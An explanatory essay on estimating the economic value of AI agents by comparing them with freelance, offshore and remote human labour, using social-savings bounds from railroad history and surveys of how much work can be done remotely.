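# What remote work and outsourcing markets reveal about the economic value of AI agents

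## The question and the three markets

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a job of many steps on a computer without a person directing each step. It might reconcile a month of invoices, build a small website or work through a queue of customer emails. Firms already buy work like this from people they never meet. Some use freelance platforms, websites such as Upwork or Fiverr where clients hire people for separate online jobs. Some use offshoring, which means having work done in another country by a contractor or the firm's own staff. Many also employ people who work from home. Agents could do work in all three markets, so people have looked to these markets for evidence of what agents are worth, but have reached opposite conclusions.

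### Two rival inferences

One answer starts from how little remote labour firms buy, even though it is cheap. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) recalls arguing at OpenAI that demand for online labour ought to show the value of artificial labour, and that this demand does not look enormous. Firms send some activities to workers overseas, but those activities are a small share of the economy. If making online labour free would not greatly increase output, then a machine that does what an online worker does adds little, however cheaply it runs.

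*Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, an older essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the same idea to its extreme. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can. According to the essay, more than seven billion general intelligences already exist in the form of people, and most of them can be hired for under two dollars an hour. The essay's question is why hundreds of millions of people with average brains fail to find work if extra minds are so valuable.

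The opposite answer starts from wages. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training agents, and measured its "market potential" by what workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Those totals include nurses and roofers as well as people who work at computers, and they come from founders describing their own prospects. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster and Mechanize investor, makes a narrower argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He writes that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so buyers would gladly spend trillions on AI that was truly as capable as those workers.

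In the argument from low demand, today's market for remote labour sets a ceiling on what agents are worth. In the argument from wages, a wage bill, the total paid to a group of workers in a year, sets something close to a floor. Both arguments depend heavily on the idea of an agent "as good as" some human worker, but the two sides have different workers in mind. Cunningham now answers his own earlier argument by saying that many people do their jobs over the internet and earn very good money, so quality must be what separates them from cheap online labour. A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that artificial workers need not resemble human ones in speed, cost or ability to coordinate, even if they were no cleverer. The essayist Gwern, in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, attributes low demand to the difficulty of handing work over to anyone. Patel's claim applies only to AI that matches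 a knowledge worker, and he thought the models of December 2025 fell far short of that.

### A freelance contract

Stanton and Thomas's *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* describes how hiring works on one large platform. A buyer opens an account and posts a job, specifying the category, expected duration, work and skills required. Freelancers find the post by searching the site or through email alerts, and the buyer can also invite people directly. Each applicant submits a bid and a profile listing skills, past jobs and feedback scores from earlier clients. The buyer may interview some applicants, then hires someone or lets the post lapse. The buyer can monitor the work through software, the platform handles payment, and each side rates the other at the end.

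The type of contract determines what the buyer pays for. Upwork's *Decide between hourly and fixed-price contract* describes two types. Under an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time through an app and the client can check a work diary. Upwork bills the week's hours on Monday, and the client has until Friday to dispute them. Under a fixed-price contract, the client deposits the money for each stage in escrow, where the platform holds it until the client has seen the work. The client has 14 days to approve the work or ask for changes; if the client does neither, the freelancer gets the money. Upwork recommends hourly contracts when the deliverables are hard to define in advance and fixed-price contracts when the goals are clear. If a job takes twice as long as expected, the client bears the loss under an hourly contract, while the freelancer bears it under a fixed-price one.

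Like a freelancer, an AI agent takes on a bounded job, delivers it electronically and has no claim on the buyer afterwards. Both also need someone to define the job first. Upwork's chief executive told Semafor, in *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that companies get the most from freelancers when they break work down into "more atomic units" of tasks and skills. An agent that starts with only a written brief needs its work prepared in much the same way.

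Agents can also use the bidding format, at least in a laboratory. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, they post tasks, submit sealed bids with a price and a written proposal, collect payment and build reputations. Upwork's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to investors, lists AI tools as an emerging source of competition. Upwork has also been testing agents to set quality standards before it admits them as sellers, according to VentureBeat's *Upwork study shows AI agents excel with human partners but fail*.

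### An offshore services contract

In outsourcing, the buyer deals with a company and may never learn who does the work. The two sides agree on a function, such as processing insurance claims or maintaining old software, and on a price and a standard of service. The vendor then recruits, trains and supervises the staff, and replaces those who leave. Upwork sells this kind of arrangement, without tying it to a particular country, through its subsidiary Lifted, which finds the workers, invoices the client and takes responsibility for delivering the agreed outcome. A firm that offshores work to its own staff abroad has no such vendor and manages them itself, as in an ordinary workplace, but at a different wage and in another time zone.

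An agent resembles the vendor's workforce in that a company supplies it, the buyer has no reason to care which copy handles which claim, and volume can rise without the buyer recruiting anyone. The two may differ in who is responsible for mistakes. A services vendor has usually promised to correct the claims it gets wrong, while a firm that rents an agent to process claims may have to find and fix the mistakes itself.

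### A remote employee

An employer hires someone for a role whose tasks change from week to week. The employee draws a salary even in slack weeks, takes direction as things come up, and learns over time which customers need a phone call and which spreadsheets are unreliable. The employer is also responsible for payroll taxes and benefits. Some employers use an employer of record, a company that formally employs the person and, as Upwork describes its own service, handles paychecks, taxes and benefits. The wage is only part of the price of labor. For example, the Economic Report of the President (2025), the White House's yearly review of the American economy, classes remote work as a non-wage benefit.

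Forecasters usually have this seller in mind. Some researchers predict "drop-in remote workers", systems that would take up a post much as a new hire does, according to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Patel thinks that an agent with human-level ability would be easier to take on than a person, partly because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. It would also make hiring less risky, because employers can't tell good hires from bad ones until it is too late, but they could start another copy of an agent that had already proved itself. However, Patel also holds that people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training routine for every small part of their job, and he saw no robust way for the agents of 2025 to learn a company's particular skills on the job.

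### How providers charge for agents

The pricing of AI agents resembles all three arrangements. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes two main models, subscription and payment per token (tokens are the pieces of text providers count to measure use). Paying by the token is like paying by the hour. The seller earns more when the work runs long, which can reward wordiness. A subscription is closer to a salary because the fee stays the same however well the work goes, so a provider can save money by letting quality fall. Several providers now promote payment by outcome, which is nearer to a fixed-price job or a services contract. For recruitment, that could mean one fee for each candidate successfully screened and another for each hire.

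These differences can make simple price comparisons misleading. For example, estimating the cost of a finished website from a price per million tokens requires knowing how many tokens the website takes, including those used in failed attempts. Agents may also change the markets themselves. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to add frictions such as congestion.

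### Terms for measuring value

Suppose a shop hires a freelancer to translate its catalogue for $500. That is the *price*. *Willingness to pay* is the most a buyer would give for a piece of work. Suppose the shop would have paid up to $800, because it expects the foreign sales to be worth that much. *Buyer surplus* is willingness to pay minus price, summed over all purchases, so this purchase contributes $300. Stanton and Thomas define the buyer's surplus from a hire as the amount of money that would leave the buyer indifferent between that hire and not hiring on the platform at all. They stress that this is a net gain, which revenue and wage bills don't measure. Surplus also depends on the buyer's alternatives. If the shop owner's cousin would do an equally good translation for $550, the shop would pay the freelancer no more than $550, and the surplus from hiring her would fall to $50.

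The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If translators cut their rates by one percent and shops order two percent more translation, the elasticity is 2 and total spending on translation rises. If shops order only half a percent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and total spending falls.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input to production, such as remote work, can replace another. A software firm can easily swap an office-based tester for a remote one, but a restaurant short of cooks gains little from extra bookkeepers. In an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, compares two industries that machines made vastly more productive. Farming shrank to a tiny part of the American economy, while textiles grew into a key part of the economy in industrial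 Britain. In his model, automated remote work's share of output falls, as farming's did, if the elasticity is below 1, and rises, as it did in textiles, if the elasticity is above 1.

A *lower bound* is a figure the true value cannot fall below. If the shop freely and knowingly pays $500 for the translation, the translation is worth at least $500 to it. An *upper bound* is a figure the true value cannot exceed. As long as the translator will do the job for $500, the shop will not pay anyone else more for an identical translation, so $500 is also an upper bound on what a rival seller can charge.

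### Four things called "the value of agents"

Now suppose an agent produces an equally good translation for $50, with no extra checking, and costs its provider $20 to run. The question of what the agent is worth here has at least four answers.

*What buyers pay* is $50. This is the figure that turns up in a provider's revenue.

*What buyers gain* is $450, because the shop used to pay $500 for the same translation. The gain would be $750 compared with having no translation.

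*What society gains after workers' losses* also counts everyone else's gains and losses. Suppose the translator would have done the $500 job for as little as $400, because her time is worth that much to her in its next best use. Losing the job then costs her $100. The provider makes $30 after computing costs. The total is 450 − 100 + 30, or $380, which equals the $400 value of her freed time minus the $20 cost of computing. But if she can find nothing else to do and gets nothing from the idle hours, she loses the full $500, and the total is minus $20.

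*The change in GDP*, the value of the final goods and services a country produces, can be different again. The translation is an input to the shop's business, so GDP stays the same if the shop keeps selling the same goods at the same prices and the translator takes no other paid work. This is true even if she enjoys the free time and society is $380 better off. GDP rises if she moves to other paid work or the shop expands. If the translator lives abroad and the agent's provider is at home, the shop's country no longer imports $500 of translation, so its GDP rises by $500 and her country's falls by $500.

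The two rival inferences concern different items on this list. Cunningham asked whether output would explode, which is a question about GDP. Barnett and colleagues were estimating the size of a market, which is a question about what buyers might pay. Barnett's separate estimate for Epoch AI is also about GDP, so it answers a different question from the Mechanize wage totals, though Barnett contributed to both.

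## When the price of human work bounds the value of an agent

The market for human work provides better evidence of what buyers gain than of the other three quantities. If an agent's work is as good as the human work it replaces, prices and volumes in that market give a lower and an upper bound on the gain. The price of human work also caps what a seller can charge for a single job. None of these figures is the same as total spending on human work today, the starting point for both rival inferences.

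### Deriving the bounds

Suppose firms buy q_h hours of some kind of human work a year, at a price of p_h per hour. Then an agent becomes available that does the work equally well but costs less, p_a for the amount a person does in an hour. Firms now buy q_a hours' worth a year.

A firm could give the agent the work it already buys from people and save p_h − p_a on every hour. It would do something else only if it expected to gain more. So buyers together gain at least (p_h − p_a) · q_h.

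The gain on the extra work, q_a − q_h, has a limit. Firms could have bought those hours before at p_h and chose not to, so none of them was worth more than p_h. At the new price, then, none can bring a gain of more than p_h − p_a. Adding the saving on the old hours gives at most (p_h − p_a) · q_a. In short:

(p_h − p_a) · q_h ≤ buyers' gain ≤ (p_h − p_a) · q_a

On a graph with price on the vertical axis and hours on the horizontal axis, the demand curve slopes down from q_h hours at p_h to q_a hours at p_a. Buyers' gain is the area to the left of the curve between the two prices. The lower bound is a rectangle of height p_h − p_a and width q_h, which fits inside that area, and the upper bound is a rectangle of the same height but width q_a, which encloses it. The rough triangle between the smaller rectangle and the curve is the gain on hours that were too expensive at p_h but are worth buying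 at p_a.

If the demand curve is a straight line, the gain lies halfway between the bounds. In *Social savings*, a survey of how economic historians value inventions, Leunig (2010) shows that the gain is closer to the lower bound if the curve flattens as the price falls. The bounds meet if buyers want the same quantity whatever the price. One of Leunig's examples is emissions testing in California, where few people have their cars tested more often than the state requires. A firm that must file one set of accounts a year is in a similar position.

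Most buyers of remote work are firms, which want it only to make something else. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, explains that the same areas still measure the gain if those firms face competition. Competition then forces each firm to pass its savings on to customers, so the area under the firms' demand curve measures what the customers gain.

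### A worked example

Suppose freelancers sell 100 million hours of bookkeeping a year at $40 an hour, so clients spend $4 billion. Agents then offer the same work for $4 an hour. Clients save $36 an hour, so the lower bound on the agents' value is $36 times 100 million, or $3.6 billion a year.

The exact gain depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is the same at every price, clients buy q_h · (p_h/p_a)^e hours from agents. Their gain is the area to the left of the demand curve between p_a and p_h. This area equals p_h · q_h · ln(p_h/p_a) if e = 1, and p_h · q_h · [1 − (p_a/p_h)^(1−e)] / (1 − e) otherwise.

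| Elasticity | Hours bought from agents | Spending on agents | Lower bound | Buyers' gain | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | $0.4 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 0.5 | 316 million | $1.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 1 | 1 billion | $4 billion | $3.6 billion | $9.2 billion | $36 billion |
| 2 | 10 billion | $40 billion | $3.6 billion | $36 billion | $360 billion |

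Buyers' gain from agents and their spending on agents can therefore each be slightly below today's spending of $4 billion or many times above it. The $4 billion limits only how much clients can save on the work they already buy, because even an agent that cost nothing could not save them more than they now pay.

Cunningham's old argument from the small market for online labour works if demand barely responds to price. If demand does respond, the saving on existing purchases is only a lower bound on the gain, and most of the gain may come from work that clients don't buy at $40.

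The argument from wages rests on a different unstated assumption, that sellers of agents would earn as much as the current wage bill. The wage bill is p_h · q_h, whereas the sellers would receive p_a · q_a. These are equal if agents sell the same number of hours at the human price, or if the elasticity of demand is exactly 1, so that clients spend $4 billion however cheap the work becomes. If agents took over all of the work at a tenth of the human price, their sellers would earn about a third of the old wage bill with an elasticity of 0.5, and ten times the old wage bill with an elasticity of 2.

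The bounds are also further apart when the price falls more. For a small cut, they nearly coincide, and the gain is roughly current spending times the percentage cut. The same idea underlies Hulten's theorem about whole economies. For a tenfold fall with an elasticity of 1, Leunig calculates that the true gain is only 26 percent of the upper bound, as in the table. He also applies his formula to the economist James Foreman-Peck's estimates for passenger railways in England and Wales in 1865. If rail travel cost an eighth as much as stagecoach travel and the elasticity was 1.3, the upper bound was 4.5 times the true gain. With a twelvefold fall and an elasticity of 1.5, it was 7.7 times as large.

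Leunig concludes that the two measures give similar results for modest improvements to things people already buy in quantity. They differ more when the price falls dramatically, demand is elastic and earlier sales were small. Agent work sold at a tenth of the human price, in a market that is now small, could easily meet these conditions.

### Fogel's railroads

Researchers who study freelance work can observe p_h and q_h today and make a reasonable guess at p_a, but they can't yet observe q_a. They can therefore calculate the lower bound but not the upper one. Economic historians often know how much people bought after an invention arrived but have to reconstruct what the alternative would have cost, so they have worked mostly with the upper bound.

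Robert Fogel made the method famous in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962). Many historians believed that American growth had depended on the railroad. Fogel took the farm produce that moved from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890 and asked how much more it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same cities without trains. He called this extra cost the "social saving". In the notation above, it is (p_h − p_a) · q_a, with boats and wagons in place of human workers and trains in place of agents.

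Fogel pointed out that this figure was too high. Without railroads, the country could have grown more of its food in the East and South, or moved some resources out of farming. The overestimate suited his purpose, because if even an inflated figure was small, railroads could not have been indispensable.

The result depended heavily on what rail was compared with. Moving goods by wagon cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, while rail cost less than a cent. Fogel multiplied the 25 cents by 12.7 million tons of corn and wheat and an average journey of 900 miles, which came to $2.86 billion. With livestock and road maintenance included, he put the total at about $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP. But all the main Midwestern markets were on navigable water. When Fogel compared trains with boats, the saving on this trade fell to about 1 percent of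 national income.

In his 1964 book, Fogel extended the calculation to shorter journeys and other freight, though not to passengers. According to Leunig, he found that the total did not exceed 4.7 percent of GNP. The economic historian Lance Davis, reviewing the book, summarized its conclusion as saying that without railroads, the United States would have reached its actual income per person of January 1, 1890, by March 31 of that year.

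Fogel also showed why rapid adoption is weak evidence of a large economic gain. If rail became two cents a bushel cheaper than water, a Chicago wheat shipper making nine cents a bushel would raise his profit by 22 percent by switching, so he and every other shipper would switch. Yet the total saving on the wheat that moved from boats to trains would have been only $3.3 million. Similarly, agents could take over a whole category of freelance work by being slightly cheaper, and buyers would gain very little.

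Heavy use can also be a misleading sign of value. Leunig cites Albert Fishlow, another railroad historian, who found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8 percent of the total social saving, since they tended to follow routes that already had good canals. The most valuable lines replaced wagons. An agent may likewise be worth most where human help is expensive or hard to get, even if it does most of its work where freelancers are plentiful.

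Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013) turns this into a question to ask of any innovation: "What is it substituting for?" Comparing an agent with a salaried employee in San Francisco, when an equally good contractor in Manila would take the job, repeats the mistake of comparing railroads only with wagons.

### Is the upper bound really an upper bound?

J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton objected in 1972 that Fogel's method treats demand as completely unresponsive to price, and Fogel agreed. Leunig recounts that with an elasticity of 1, Fogel's agricultural saving would fall by 28 percent, and the saving that Boyd and Walton calculated for passengers would fall by 45 percent. If demand responds to price, the true gain is smaller than the method estimates, so the upper bound still holds.

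Paul David's 1969 criticism was more damaging. Cheap transport lets other industries grow, and if their costs fall as they get bigger, the economy gains a benefit that is not counted in the transport bill. David suggested that such benefits could be ten times the social saving. Leunig notes that David named no industries where this had happened, but offers the example of Sears's mail-order business, which relied on reaching customers across the country quickly and reliably.

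In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel replied to David's argument by examining what he considered the best case for it, Bessemer steel. He reasoned that without the railroads' demand for it, the country might have had only smaller and more expensive steelworks. He estimated the extra loss at no more than $7 million, or 0.06 percent of GNP.

The dispute has since reopened on different grounds. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) used county records from the Census of Manufactures to compare counties that gained more access to markets as the rail network spread with counties that gained less. Manufacturers were spending only about 80 percent of their revenue on materials, labour and capital. Hornbeck and Rotemberg interpret the gap as a sign that firms were producing too little, for example because they couldn't borrow or kept prices high. When railroads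 led these firms to expand, the extra output was worth more than the extra inputs cost.

On this account, American productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railroads, before counting higher transport costs. Adding the 2.7 percent loss from transport costs in Fogel's book brings the total to 8.2 percent, about three times Fogel's figure. If the estimate also allows for a smaller population, with fewer immigrants arriving, the productivity loss rises to 27 percent. These numbers depend on treating the gap between revenue and costs as inefficiency, but they show how far an "upper bound" can fall short of the full loss.

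The same gap could exist for agents. The upper bound assumes that firms turned down extra hours because those hours were worth less than p_h. A small company that can't get a loan may have turned down hours that were worth much more. A firm with little competition may have turned them down because selling more would lower its prices, even though its customers would have valued the extra output. Crafts cites an estimate that market power made the usual measure of transport benefits about 10 percent too low in Britain in the late 1990s. Crafts also cites simulations in which the benefits of firms clustering together raised the total by as much as 50 percent.

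### The ceiling on the price of one job

Today's price for human work sets a firm limit on what an agent can charge for the same work, as it did for the $500 translation. If a bookkeeper will close a company's monthly accounts for $800, an agent that does the job equally well and equally fast can charge at most $800. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) builds this rule into a model of the economy. In the model, firms use no AI if it costs more than the workers it can replace, replace all of those workers if it costs less, and use a mixture only if the costs are equal. As AI becomes more productive, it reaches one threshold at which firms begin to adopt it and a second at which it has replaced all the workers it can.

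The ceiling applies to the whole job, however long the agent takes. If the accounts take a bookkeeper 20 hours at $40 an hour, the provider of an agent that finishes in ten minutes can still charge up to $800 when speed doesn't matter to the client. Competition between providers may push the price far below that.

When speed does matter, the ceiling can rise. A client who needs the accounts before tomorrow's board meeting might pay well over $800. Similarly, Crafts notes that rail passengers often paid more than the fare for the older form of transport, because no stagecoach or boat could go as fast at any price.

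A bookkeeper's rate of $40 an hour limits what an agent can charge only if the client can also find a bookkeeper available at that rate, and a client who suddenly needs 5,000 of them probably can't. A limit on the price of each job also doesn't limit a provider's total revenue. In the worked example, agents charge a tenth of the human price, but with an elasticity of 2, clients spend ten times as much on agents as they used to spend on freelancers.

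### What breaks the bounds

Both bounds depend on the agent's work being as good as a human's. If it is worse, paying p_a doesn't get buyers the work they used to buy. If it is better, the extra hours may be worth more than p_h.

Besides the price, buyers also bear a *delegation cost*, which is what it takes to specify, explain, supervise and check someone else's work. Suppose this is $20 per hour of bookkeeping, whether a person or an agent does it. The full cost of an hour then falls from $60 to $24. The saving is still $36 an hour, so the lower bound remains $3.6 billion, but the full cost has fallen only 2.5-fold. If demand responds to the full cost with an elasticity of 1, clients buy 250 million hours from agents instead of a billion, and gain $5.5 billion instead of $9.2 billion.

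Agents may need more checking than people do. If delegating to an agent costs $50 an hour and delegating to a freelancer costs $20, the full cost falls only from $60 to $54, and the lower bound shrinks from $3.6 billion to $600 million. If delegating to the agent costs $56 an hour, the agent saves nothing, even at a price of $4.

If agents are easier to delegate to, the error goes the other way. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) argues that even a freelancer takes significant effort to bring up to speed, and that agents will therefore make "micro-tasks" feasible. Imagine a 15-minute job worth $25 to a shop owner. A freelancer would charge $10, but briefing her would take $20 of the owner's time, so the owner never posts the job. An agent that charges $1 and takes $4 of the owner's time to brief would leave the owner $20 better off. The two prices differ by only $9, so an upper bound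 calculated from them is too low.

Some work has no human price. For example, no company can hire people to read each of its ten million customer messages within a second of arrival. For such work q_h is zero, so the lower bound is zero, which is correct but not useful. The upper bound can't be calculated either, because it requires a price at which buyers turned the work down, and nobody has ever offered the work at any price.

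Economists can estimate how much consumers gain from a new product once it is on sale. Crafts cites Jerry Hausman's estimate that voice messaging brought American consumers $1.27 billion a year, and a rule of thumb that puts the gain at half of current revenue divided by the price elasticity. A service with $1 billion of annual revenue and an elasticity of 2 would give its buyers about $250 million a year. But this calculation needs sales data for the new service, which freelance prices don't provide.

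Finally, p_h may fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a perfect substitute for labour. Adding more AI lowers the wage, except in the extreme case where workers would all stop working rather than accept any less. It also lowers what owners of AI can earn from it, because AI and workers compete for the same work. A provider that plans to charge just under today's $40 may find that freelancers have cut their rates to $15.

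Falling wages also make it easy to underestimate the gain from agents if it is measured later. Suppose agents cost $4 an hour and freelance rates have fallen from $40 to $15. Comparing current prices gives a saving of $11 an hour, but without agents clients would still be paying $40, so the correct saving is $36.

### Buyers' gain and society's gain

When a freelancer cuts her rate from $40 to $15 to keep a client, the client gains the $25 an hour that she loses, so society as a whole gains nothing. Leunig reports that Peter McClelland made this point against Fogel in 1968, arguing that a fall in prices without a fall in costs only transfers money from sellers to buyers.

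The translator's case extends to a whole market of freelancers who lose their work. Let r be what an hour of their time is worth in its next best use, and let c be the provider's cost of supplying an hour's worth of agent work. If agents take over all the old hours, then:

society's gain = buyers' gain − (p_h − r) · q_h + (p_a − c) · q_a

The second term is the workers' loss and the third is the provider's profit. In the bookkeeping example with an elasticity of 1, buyers gain $9.2 billion. Suppose competition keeps the agents' price equal to their cost, so providers make no profit. If the displaced bookkeepers find other work worth $30 an hour, they lose $10 on each of 100 million hours, and society gains $8.2 billion. If their time has no other use, they lose the full $4 billion and society gains $5.2 billion.

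With an elasticity of zero, buyers gain $3.6 billion and bookkeepers with no other use for their time lose $4 billion, so society loses $400 million. It lost $20 in the same way when the translator's freed hours went unused.

Fogel avoided this problem by assuming that all resources not needed for transport would have remained fully employed. This sets r equal to p_h in the formula, which removes the workers' loss. The assumption is easier to accept for an economy with decades to adjust than for a bookkeeper in the year after her clients leave.

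The provider's profit may be a small part of the total gain. Crafts reports that British railways earned their investors about 5 percent a year while the return to society was about 15 percent, partly because rival lines and coastal ships kept fares down. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that American railroads captured only 7 percent of the return they brought to society. If agents face similar competition, their makers' earnings will be a poor measure of how much everyone else has gained.

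The size of the gain also depends on which country it is measured for. Britain exported about half of the cotton cloth it produced during the industrial revolution, and as the price fell, much of the benefit went to foreign buyers. Crafts cites a calculation that cotton's growth was worth a little over 11 percent of British income in 1841, compared with 25 percent if one ignores the falling price of exports. With offshore work, the losses can also fall abroad. If all the clients in the zero-elasticity example live in one country and all the bookkeepers in another, the clients' country gains $3.6 billion and the bookkeepers' country loses $4 billion.

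## Studies of how much work can be done remotely

Calculating either bound for the whole economy requires knowing how much of people's current work an agent could take over. No statistical agency measures this. Economists have estimated how many jobs people could do without going to a workplace, or without living in the same country as their employer, and these estimates are often used instead.

### Jobs that people could do at home

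The best-known estimate dates from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes almost 1,000 occupations. Much of its data comes from questionnaires that workers fill in about their own jobs. For a typical occupation, about 25 workers had answered each question.

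Dingel and Neiman chose 15 conditions that would rule out working from home and excluded any occupation that met at least one. Some conditions concern the work setting, such as the average worker using email less than once a month or spending most of the time walking or running. Others concern activities that workers rate as very important, such as operating vehicles or dealing directly with the public. They then added up the workers in the remaining occupations, using official employment figures for 2018.

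Those occupations held 37 percent of American jobs. Because they paid better than average, they accounted for 46 percent of all wages, assuming that everyone works the same hours. The study classed all computing jobs as possible to do remotely, along with 97 percent of legal jobs, 65 percent of office and administrative jobs, 5 percent of jobs for healthcare practitioners and no construction jobs. The share of jobs that can be done remotely is lower in poorer countries, and may be only half as high where income per person is less than a third of the American level. Applying an American percentage to the world's wages could therefore overstate the value of work that can be done remotely.

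Dingel and Neiman call their 37 percent estimate an upper bound because they excluded only jobs with an obvious obstacle to working from home and ignored factors that would make it difficult. For example, they counted 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. That seemed sensible when so many schools were teaching online, but excluding teachers lowers the total by about six percentage points.

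The method also excludes some jobs that can be done from home. When the two economists rated occupations by hand, both thought that travel agents and telephone operators could work from home, but the method had excluded them based on the O*NET answers. It excluded 8.6 percent of all jobs only because they involve dealing with the public, which some of those workers presumably do by phone.

### Counting tasks instead of jobs

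In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used the same database but classified the individual tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task as remote or in-person, and checked a small random selection himself. The model labelled 34 percent of tasks as remote. But only 13 percent of occupations had all of their five most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18 percent had all of their top three.

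The 34 percent measures something different from Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent, so the similarity between the two does not confirm their estimate. The 13 and 18 percent figures are more comparable to the 37 percent because they also describe whole occupations, and both are less than half as large.

Barnett's explanation is that the two projects had different purposes. He says that during the pandemic people lowered their standards for what counted as doing a job adequately from a distance, whereas he wanted to know which tasks an agent operating a computer might soon perform. This is plausible for teachers. But Dingel and Neiman used surveys from before the pandemic, so the looser standard came from their choice of conditions rather than from the survey data.

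Two other differences probably matter. Dingel and Neiman classed an occupation as remote unless they found something that disqualified it, while Barnett required all of its top tasks to be labelled as remote, so one in-person task or labelling mistake was enough to rule it out. Dingel and Neiman also weighted occupations by employment, whereas Barnett apparently counted each occupation once, so the country's 1,000 or so astronomers would count as much as its million accountants.

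In Barnett's data, remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but many belong to jobs that also require being somewhere in person, a pattern that a count of jobs would miss. If each task independently had a 34 percent chance of being remote, the top three listed tasks would all be remote in only about 4 percent of occupations, and the top five in fewer than 1 percent. If every occupation were either wholly remote or wholly in-person, both figures would be 34 percent. The actual figures lie in between.

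### Jobs that could move abroad

Economists had already done a similar exercise in the 2000s, when the worry was offshoring. Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, sorted 817 occupations by asking up to three questions about each. The first was whether the worker has to be near a particular place in the United States. If so, as with a taxi driver, the job can't move abroad. If not, Blinder asked whether the worker has to be near the rest of the work unit. A computer programmer doesn't, so programming went into the most offshorable group. A factory worker does, so Blinder then asked whether the whole unit could move abroad together.

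He then scored each occupation that might move abroad on a scale of up to 100. Depending on the cutoff score he used, 22.2, 25.6 or 29.0 percent of American jobs in 2004 counted as offshorable.

These totals include far too many welders and assemblers to be a good guide to the work AI agents could do. The top group, jobs that can be done outside the United States and away from colleagues, held 8.2 million of 130.3 million jobs, or about 6 percent. That undercounts computer work, because Blinder put accountants and most software engineers in the same group as factory workers, but it shows how much of the headline total is manufacturing.

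The scores were Blinder's own judgements, and he tested them in three ways. First, he compared them with scores from a formula based on five O*NET ratings, and the rank correlation was only 0.16. He ranked telemarketers eighth out of 259 occupations for offshorability, while the formula ranked them 208th. Second, a human resources professional gave the same yes-or-no answer as Blinder for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. Blinder reports a kappa of 0.79 for this comparison, but the counts in his table give about 0.44. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Third, 901 business students at Harvard repeated the exercise in teams. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with his, and they put the offshorable share between 21 and 42 percent.

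Jobs within an occupation can be very different, so Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed individual workers, reaching 2,513 people by telephone in the summer of 2008. The share of jobs that could be offshored was 25.3 percent when they asked people directly whether their work could be done at a remote location, 27.5 percent when they inferred it from answers about face-to-face contact and loss of quality, and about 23 percent when professional coders judged it from each person's job description.

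These totals are close, but the methods often classed different jobs as offshorable. Any two of them agreed on 70 to 79 percent of jobs, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most jobs are not offshorable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.19 and 0.47. In the worst case, the coders classed 20.3 percent of jobs as offshorable and the workers classed 25.7 percent, but only 8.1 percent of jobs were in both groups, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

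Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, used the location of producers, rather than asking people, to infer which services can be sold at a distance. They expected producers of these services to gather in a few places and sell to the rest of the country, as insurers do in Hartford, and producers of other services to be spread out near their customers. By this test, about 28 percent of employment was in tradable occupations. The test has some odd results, since manicurists also gather in big cities even though manicures must be done in person.

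They therefore built a second index from eleven O*NET work activities, in which computer use raised an occupation's tradability score and caring for others lowered it. This put 27.4 percent of service employment in the most tradable group, but the size of that group partly reflects their decision to divide occupations roughly into thirds. The two measures placed 41 percent of occupations in the same third, compared with about 33 percent expected from random sorting into equal thirds.

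The two measures differ most on office and administrative work, which agents seem best placed to do. Classifying jobs by location put 93 percent of this employment in the least tradable class, because every town has clerks, while classifying them by task content put 64 percent in the most tradable class. Task content is surely the better guide for agents, because the location of clerks in 2000 reflects where their employers were, not whether the work could be done elsewhere.

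### Days people actually work from home

*SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports how much work people actually do from home, whereas the estimates above are of how much could be done remotely. It uses a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. In July 2026, people worked about 26 percent of full paid days at home. Over the year to August, 12 percent of full-time employees were fully remote, 26 percent split the week between home and workplace, and 62 percent were always on site.

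| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people could do entirely at home | 37% |
| Barnett | Tasks labelled remote | 34% |
| Barnett | Occupations whose top five tasks are all remote | 13% |
| Blinder | Jobs that could move abroad, factories included | 22–29% |
| Blinder and Krueger | The same, judged job by job | 23–28% |
| Jensen and Kletzer | Employment in geographically concentrated occupations | 28% |
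| Barrero and colleagues | Full paid days worked at home | 26% |
| Barrero and colleagues | Full-time employees who are fully remote | 12% |

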